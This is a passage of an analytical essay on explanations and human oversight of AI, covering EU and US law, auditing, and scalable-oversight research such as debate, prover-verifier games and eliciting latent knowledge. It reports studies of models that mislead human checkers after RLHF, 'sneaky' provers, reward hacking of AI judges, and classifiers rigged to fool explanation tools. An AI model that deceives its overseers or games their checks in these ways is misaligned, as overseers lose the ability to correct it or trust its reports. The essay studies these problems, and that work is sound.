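| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | Accuracy, limits and known risks | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer | Means to interpret and override outputs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | The system's role and the decision's main elements | August 2026, with doubts |

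An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, set the later dates. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, gives these examples in its guide *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*.

Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, so it seems to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027. Systems already in use by then will mostly stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. If a bank refuses someone a loan today, that person therefore probably can't rely on Article 86. This is only the most natural reading,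 since no court has yet ruled on how these provisions fit together.

The mole patient may fall outside both rights to an explanation. A dermatologist makes the diagnosis, so the decision isn't solely automated, and if the classifier counts as a medical device under Annex I, Article 86 doesn't cover it. The clinic would eventually be entitled to the classifier's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its results for particular groups. The patient would have to rely on the clinic to pass this information on, or on other law, such as the rules on consent to treatment.

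Consumer groups want the EU to interpret Article 86 broadly. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation should let people spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of effective human oversight, and complain about them. BEUC also wants deployers to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons when they refuse a request for an explanation.

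BEUC is right that people can't use a right to complain if they don't know what happened. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the right to contest a decision. But no account of a single refusal, however clear, can show that the training data were biased. A consumer needs an auditor's findings to learn that, so it would help to include in the explanation whether anyone had audited the system and where to find the results.

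### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants to the specific principal reasons, so a lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B puts faithfulness before plausibility. A lender must give the true reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the commentary lets the lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In the invented scoring example, a lender that treated the address and the missed payment as principal reasons would have to name both. The applicant would learn what to check, but not how far short they had fallen.

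The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued two circulars on how these rules apply to newer models. In the first, from 2022, the CFPB said that lenders who used complex algorithms, including AI, in any part of a credit decision still had to give specific reasons, according to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault.

The second CFPB circular, from 2023, concerned the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for a lender to tick. The list gives lenders a ready-made vocabulary, but a model may rely on something that isn't in it. The CFPB thought "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped.

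The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the first withdrawal to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the Act or the regulation, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but they have less official advice on how specific to be.

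The CFPB later changed Regulation B itself. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announces a lawsuit over the CFPB's decision to remove or narrow three protections. Rouzer's employer, the National Consumer Law Center, represents the plaintiffs. Judging by the CFPB's November 2025 proposal, one of the three is protection against *disparate impact*, in which a rule that looks neutral unjustifiably harms one group. This matters for auditors because nobody can detect disparate impact from a single refusal.

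PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that records of rent and employment can act as proxies for unfair lending. A letter that gives "rental history" as the reason for denying credit could be specific and true without telling the applicant whether that factor mostly excluded people of one race.

Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also treat loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

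Showing all the data should help people find errors, but a long list alone has the same fault as the formula in CK's case, because the applicant can't tell which items mattered. Bank customers in Colorado will be better off if the bank's federal notice names the main reasons and the state disclosure lets them check the data behind those reasons.

### What an auditor can conclude from explanations

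An auditor has to consider that a company may tamper with its explanations. LIME and SHAP calculate feature weights by running the model on altered inputs, which often look unlike any real case. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that exploited this. The classifiers discriminated by race or sex on inputs that looked real but used a harmless factor on inputs that looked altered, so the feature weights pointed to the harmless factor.

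Dimanov and colleagues found another way in the same year, by retraining models so that a sensitive feature appeared unimportant under several explanation methods while the models remained unfair. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, cite both results as a reason to teach readers that explanations can deceive. The experiments show that such tampering is possible, but they don't show that companies do it.

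Honest explanations can still be useful to an auditor as leads, as when a saliency map highlights the corners of a photograph, but a sensible-looking one doesn't clear the system. For the mole classifier, the division might look like this:

| Auditor's question | Use of explanations | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do ink marks affect the output? | A lead, if some of them mention ink | The same photographs with ink added and removed |
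| Does it miss more melanomas on darker skin? | Very little | Biopsy and follow-up results sorted by skin tone |
| Is this the version that the clinic uses? | None | Software records and logs |

The better evidence requires access, which the amended AI Act gives to some public bodies. The EU's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to explain their AI systems and provide access to them. It can also copy data, question staff and appoint independent auditors. National bodies that protect fundamental rights have the narrower power to obtain documents that companies and authorities have created or kept under the Act.

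A company's documents use the company's own categories. If the company has never recorded skin tone, an equality body could read every file without finding the table at the start of this section. An auditor who wants that table has to get the photographs and biopsy results, and have someone assess each patient's skin tone. The auditor also has to choose how many groups to use. Two broad groups could hide a high miss rate among patients with the darkest skin, while six narrow ones might leave too few melanomas in each to estimate a miss rate reliably.

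### Standards that vary by audience

Three documents on good practice distinguish between kinds of reader. One of them, IEEE 7001 (2021), a standard from an international association of engineers, has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, each running from 0 (no transparency) to 5. On the scale for users, the first level above 0 requires a manual. At higher levels, users can ask the system why it has just done something and, higher still, what it would do in a hypothetical situation. A system can score 4 for users and 1 for investigators, so a good explanation for one group doesn't make up for a poor one for another.

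The US standards agency NIST takes a more general approach in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8312, 2021). Under its "meaningful" principle, a system should provide explanations that their intended readers can understand. Accuracy is a separate principle, so an explanation that everyone understands can still fail by being inaccurate. The other two principles are that a system should provide explanations at all and that it should operate only within the limits of what it was designed for. The principles include no scales, which makes them easier to apply to any system but harder to enforce.

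The Alan Turing Institute and Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance in 2020 that describes six types of explanation. *Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) summarises them as rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Each type has an *outcome* part, which explains the decision itself in everyday language, and a *process* part, which explains how the organisation designed and used the system.

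The patient with the mole would mainly want the outcome part of the rationale and the name of someone who can review the decision. An auditor would start with the process parts on fairness and safety, but those describe what the organisation did, so the auditor would still have to check whether it worked. The guidance is not a statutory code.

Of the three, IEEE 7001 is the most useful for an auditor because it has separate requirements for certifiers and investigators. But none of them specifies who chooses the concepts, so in practice the organisation that builds or uses the system chooses them. The EU's standards may eventually say more. As of October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

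### Lacking the words for a wrong

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), gives a reason to care who chooses the concepts used in an explanation. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because of a professor's unwanted sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to say why she had left. She had no name for what had happened, so she cited personal reasons, and the authorities rejected her claim. Wood and other women later settled on the term "sexual harassment".

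Fricker calls this *hermeneutical injustice*. People suffer it when they can't make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, because their group has had too little part in shaping shared concepts. Fricker contrasts Wood with someone whose illness medicine doesn't yet understand. That person also lacks a concept they need, but because of bad luck rather than this kind of injustice.

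The philosophers Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl apply the idea to algorithms in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, arguing that profiling can deprive people of the means to understand what is happening to them. Wood found the words by talking to other women with similar experiences, but people whom a program has sorted into a group usually don't know who else is in it, so they can't easily compare experiences.

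The idea fits some cases better than others. CK understood what a credit refusal was but lacked a true account of her own. A patient who has never heard of a pigment network isn't wronged by that either, since a dermatologist can explain it. The idea would better fit a tenant whose rental record counts against them because of how other people in similar buildings have paid. If the lender's form has no entry for that, the refusal letter might give "rental history" as the reason, and the tenant might look for a mistake of their own. Like Wood, they would have to use a form that has no category for what happened to them.

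### Should affected people help choose the concepts?

One argument for involving the readers of explanations in designing them is that they know things the designers don't. Bhatt and colleagues report on a one-day workshop at which 33 people discussed explanations for readers outside the companies that build AI. Participants wanted community experts to help develop explanations. They also thought that naming the data behind a decision would let people object to data that should not count. In one of their scenarios, an automated system rejects applications to rent a flat and gives reasons. Brokers and applicants who know how the system works would use the reasons to improve their next application, while people already at a disadvantage would keep getting rejected. Designers are unlikely to notice this if they test the explanations only on people like themselves.

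The workshop is weak evidence that participation works, because it collected opinions and did not test any explanations. It also recommended involving people affected by AI systems, but nobody attended specifically in that role. The participants were 15 people from machine-learning development, 9 policymakers, 6 legal experts and 3 designers.

The most obvious objection is cost, because each new concept needs labelled examples. SkinCon lost more than half of its terms because they had too few. Some requests would cost much more than labelling. For example, patients might reasonably ask the classifier to consider whether a mole looks unlike their others, which dermatologists also look for. A classifier that gets one mole per photograph can't make that comparison, so the clinic would have to collect different photographs. It would be much cheaper to ask patients what they want considered before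 collecting the data.

Even dermatologists often disagree about signs of melanoma, and patients would probably disagree more about signs they had named themselves. Patients' interests can also conflict, since someone who has had an unnecessary biopsy may want different warnings from someone whose melanoma the clinic missed. The people with time for meetings may also be more like the well-informed rental applicants than the ones who keep getting rejected.

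The last objection is that everyday words are less precise, which left the expert worse off in the payoff example. This is a good reason to keep the technical term but a weaker reason to exclude patients, because the clinic can use both versions and check that they lead to the same predictions.

These objections are weaker when affected people help choose the categories an auditor uses, rather than the concepts the model uses. If patients ask for results by skin tone, nobody has to retrain the classifier or label examples of a new sign. If they disagree about how to group skin tones, the auditor can publish the results for each grouping. The original figures remain available, so no precision is lost. The main drawback is reduced privacy, because somebody has to record a sensitive fact about each patient, and patients should have a say in that too.

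## Oversight by people who know less than the model

An auditor can wait for the biopsy results, but an overseer often has to approve or stop a decision before anyone knows how it will turn out. The ability to interpret outputs, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires, may be hard to provide when the system knows more than the overseer does. The worry can take the form of an argument:

1. To oversee a decision, a person must judge the system's reasons for it.
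2. People can judge only reasons stated in concepts that they have or can learn.
3. Some of an advanced system's reasons can't be stated in such concepts without losing what matters.
4. So people can't oversee some of its decisions through explanation.

Suppose the mole classifier outputs "harmless" because of a pattern that no dermatologist has noticed. A dermatologist can accept or ignore the output but, on this argument, can't judge whether the pattern is a good reason for it.

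The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, because overseeing a decision through explanation means judging the reasons for it. Premise 1 makes the conclusion alarming. If people can oversee a system without judging its reasons, they could control what it does without understanding all of those reasons.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasons

Mathematics is the clearest case against premise 1. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. An overseer who runs the checker doesn't need to know why the proof works or how an AI system found it. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Reading it without a break at one line a second would take 150 days, but a large enough computer can check it.

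Somebody still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*. This statement is well-formed in Lean but false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

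People would soon notice that mistake, because the checker should reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone added two conditions that no numbers can meet together, the statement would be true only because it never applied to anything, and the checker would accept a proof a few lines long.

A Lean expert would spot the problem with zero immediately, but some statements are much harder to read. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library just to state the conjecture. The company Axiom has used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem says, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully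 checked the hardest ones. Xena considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement by far the strongest evidence that it is right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the list wrong too, and the statement would then have been impossible to prove.

Lean code can also prove less than its readers assume. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems in them that come with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but someone who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

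Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They think that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, but that a hasty attempt to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage. One reason to agree is that later theorems will depend on whatever definitions end up in Lean's libraries.

In mathematics, then, the overseer can mostly read statements instead of proofs. This saves a lot of work and is a good answer to premise 1, but the overseer still has to understand the concepts in the statements.

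Few other decisions can be expressed as a formal statement to prove. Nobody can write down in Lean what it means for a mole to be harmless, but the clinic can compare the classifier's outputs with biopsies and follow-up visits. A bank can't check its loan refusals this way, because it never finds out whether the applicants would have repaid. And if an action can't be undone, checking its result comes too late to prevent any harm.

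An overseer who can't check a whole answer may still be able to check parts of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person who questions a single model over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives a round at most 30% of the time. It survives five independent rounds at most 0.3⁵ of the time, or about 0.2%.

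If the overseer rejects any claim that fails a single check, they could mistakenly reject up to 41% of true claims over the same five rounds. The rounds also may not be independent, because someone who misunderstands a technical term will probably misunderstand it every time.

### Solutions written to be checked

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this property legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They distinguish it from explaining how a model reasoned. A reader can find any mistakes in a legible solution without knowing how the model produced it.

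Their method uses school mathematics problems with known answers:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on solutions from all the earlier rounds, and the cycle repeats.

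The ideal result, which real models can only approach, would have two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

As training went on, people working under time limits got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the prover was trained only with the small verifier. But they got worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method therefore trains the prover to deceive more skilfully as well as to explain more clearly, and overseers benefit only if they get the helpful solutions.

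Training for legibility also reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. A prover trained only to be correct solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests avoiding this tax by leaving the original solver unchanged and training a separate model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. In early experiments, this improved legibility without harming accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

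Most adults already have the concepts they need for school mathematics. These experiments therefore show that a model can set out familiar reasoning more clearly, but not whether the same training would help a reader who lacks the concepts.

### Help from experts and other models

Premise 2 concerns what a person can judge, but overseers don't have to judge everything themselves. A medical director who can't read skin images can ask a dermatologist. The director only needs someone they trust to have the concept. If no human expert has it, the director may have only another model to consult.

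Researchers can test whether such advice works by *sandwiching*, an approach that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with a lot of outdated and mistaken material. Non-clinicians try to get only good advice from it without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Clinicians then judge how well they did. If a method works in such tests, people have some reason to rely on it for tasks where nobody can check the results.

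Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version that replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions. People who could chat with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without help. The results come from only four people on each of two tasks, because the researchers excluded one person from each group of five for doing too well unaided.

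Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found that, on questions testing specialised knowledge, people were less likely to answer correctly when their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. Perhaps they did well by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone without any real oversight, but it will stop helping once the model knows everything the person does.

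Recchia and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment, asking 192 people questions they were unlikely to know the answers to, about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model answered three in four questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. They scored about 55% on their own and 71% after questioning the model, which was less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

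More time didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading the model's answer. Half of them also received suggestions from the model about what to look up. This group scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

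Non-experts may find it easier to guide a model before it does the work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people specify a website through a series of small choices. Users can also reply that they don't care or don't know. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting specifications met 55% of the requirements on a target list, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 62% and 57%.

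However, most of the non-expert users in this experiment were simulated by a language model that had access to the target requirements. The results suggest that small questions are good at drawing out what someone already wants, but are weaker evidence that a real non-expert could recognise a bad specification.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Its supporters hope that lies will be harder to defend than to expose. The judge can concentrate on the points where the models disagree. If one model argued that a dark patch on the mole was a blue-white veil and the other that it was ink, the dermatologist could settle the question by wiping the skin.

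Experiments often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technological topics that few people know much about.

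| Study | Accuracy without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% and 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% and 41% | 49% | 58% |

Where accuracy without help has two figures, the left one is for people who then heard one adviser and the right one is for people who then read a debate.

Debate did better each time, but the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had the important advantage of knowing the concepts needed to understand the story. They lacked only its text. The models could quote the story, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text, so the judges could rely on those quotations. More persuasive debaters made these judges more accurate, but AI judges with a single adviser became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

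The judges in Carro and colleagues' study saw only the arguments, and their gain is less certain. Those who read a debate began at 41% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. If they had learned nothing and guessed again, their average would probably have risen towards 50%. Their final score of 58% comes from about 90 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%. Judges who felt very sure after the debate were right about 75% of the time, so an overseer might act on confident judgements and refer the rest to someone else.

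Comparing debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time also makes debate look better than it might in ordinary use. Rahman and colleagues found that when people began with the right answer and such an adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept their answer. Recchia and colleagues' first study is closer to ordinary use. Some participants in it read arguments for both answers before they questioned the model. They caught more of its mistakes than the other participants did, but scored only 73% overall, slightly below the 75% they would have got by accepting everything.

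Replacing the human judge with a weaker model doesn't reliably help. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Debate helped the three pairs of models that met both conditions and made no difference to the two that met neither. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a debate. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

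*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that honesty is each model's best strategy in its debate protocol, whatever the other model does. If a claim that depends on many smaller claims is wrong, one model can find a flawed part and show it to a human judge. The paper also proves a minimum number of human judgements that any protocol needs to find the flaw if it has no information about how people make those judgements. The judge must still be able to assess the part the model finds. Debate may greatly reduce the number of concepts an overseer needs, but premise 2 still applies to the ones that remain.

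### The diamond and the camera

Premise 3 is about translating a model's concepts into human ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A good predictor has to track what happens in the vault, but it might do so with concepts quite unlike "diamond" or "thief". The owners therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions in English, such as "Is the diamond still there?", using the predictor's internal activity.

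The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. They hope to get a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor has worked out. But they might get a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the camera would believe.

| What happens | Camera picture | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
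| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters give correct answers in the cases the owners can label. They differ in the last case, where the owners would be fooled, so a perfect score in training doesn't show which reporter the owners have.

This problem would exist even if premise 3 were false. Anyone can understand "The diamond is gone", and the sentence contains everything the owners need to know. But they can't tell whether the reporter's answer matches what the predictor has computed. This is a problem of faithfulness, and a larger vocabulary wouldn't solve it.

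Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider many solutions and look for a case where each would fail. The owners could label harder cases by using more cameras and getting help from other AI systems, but the reporter could then learn to simulate these better-informed owners. The owners could also choose the simplest reporter that fits the training data. A direct translator might be simpler because it can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while a human simulator needs a model of a person. But if the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones, translating them could be more complicated than modelling a person, and the simplest reporter would then be the human simulator.

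The researcher John Wentworth conjectures, more hopefully, that very different minds tend to settle on the same concepts because of how the world is organised. If he is right, a system that predicts well what happens in a vault will probably have something close to the human concept of a diamond, and the translation between the two will be short. The evidence from AlphaZero fits this conjecture, since its network contains many human chess concepts and grandmasters have had partial success in learning some of the network's own.

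Another reply is that the owners could ask the reporter only about facts. The system wouldn't need to share the owners' values to answer "Is the diamond on its stand?", and the owners can decide what to do with the answer. This works as long as the owners' concepts fit the situation. But suppose a plan would replace the diamond, atom by atom, with a perfect copy. The owners might not agree on whether the diamond would still be there, so neither "yes" nor "no" would tell them what they need to know. Premise 3 seems strongest in cases like this, and an advanced system could create many of them.

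In more ordinary cases, whether premise 3 holds depends on what the overseer has to decide. The dermatologist can't recognise the classifier's unfamiliar pattern, but the company might be able to report that only 4 of 1,000 biopsied moles with this pattern were melanomas. That could be enough to decide about one mole, but not to decide whether to use the classifier at another clinic. If the pattern came from the way the first clinic lights its photographs, the figure might not hold anywhere else. An overseer usually needs to know what the classifier's reason is to predict when that reason will stop working.

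### Training on human approval

The human simulator is hypothetical, but a common training method already rewards models for saying things people believe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers, a program learns to predict their ratings, and the model is trained to give answers with high predicted ratings.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects the people who check a model's answers. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

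In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had hardly become more accurate, but they had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly, and to write programs that passed people's tests while still containing mistakes. The programs had also become harder to read.

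These were small models, and people with more time might have caught more mistakes. The programming result also didn't come from training on human ratings. Wen and colleagues noticed that people usually tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. The experiment shows what happens when a model trains against a weak check that people also use. This is a problem for the idea of judging results instead of reasons, because the students could run the programs and see the results but still accepted more of the wrong ones.

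Detecting such answers automatically may be difficult. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had almost perfectly detected misbehavior in a model with a deliberately planted flaw. It did no better than chance on their own models' misleading answers.

More recent work suggests that training models through debate can reduce the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, its ratings rose while the solutions became less accurate. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic of each solution. The solver and critic competed for shares of the judge's votes, so if six of eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

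The judge remained accurate for much longer with the critic's help. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. That gain is modest, but with the critic, the solver's accuracy also stayed close to its peak as training continued. This matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The result depended on a strict word limit for the critic. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. But a critic with only 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle mistake. The judge was also a model, so the experiment doesn't show whether this training would protect people like the readers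 Palod and colleagues studied, who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer.

### Whether people can still read the reasoning

Overseers of language models may also hope to catch mistakes by reading a model's reasoning trace, which works only if the trace is faithful and people can follow it. Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model only for correct answers made its written solutions harder to evaluate, which gives some reason to worry about whether people will be able to follow traces. Rewarding a reasoning model only for its final answers likewise does little to keep its trace clear.

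*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define readability differently. Some ask people whether they can follow a trace, and others use a strong AI model as a judge. But a trace can seem coherent from one sentence to the next and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in.

Suppose a trace about a patient's medicine contains the sentences "The kidneys are working at 40% of normal. The dose should be halved." A lay reader understands both sentences but can't tell whether half is the right amount. A kidney specialist knows the rule that connects them and may not notice that the trace omits it. A strong AI judge could miss the same gap and rate the trace as easy to follow.

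A better test would use people who know about as much as the intended overseer. Researchers could remove the final answer from a trace and see whether these people can work it out from the rest. They could also insert a mistake and see who finds it. Finding a trace easy to read would not by itself help someone on either test. Repeating both tests with each new generation of models would show whether overseers were losing the ability to follow the reasoning.
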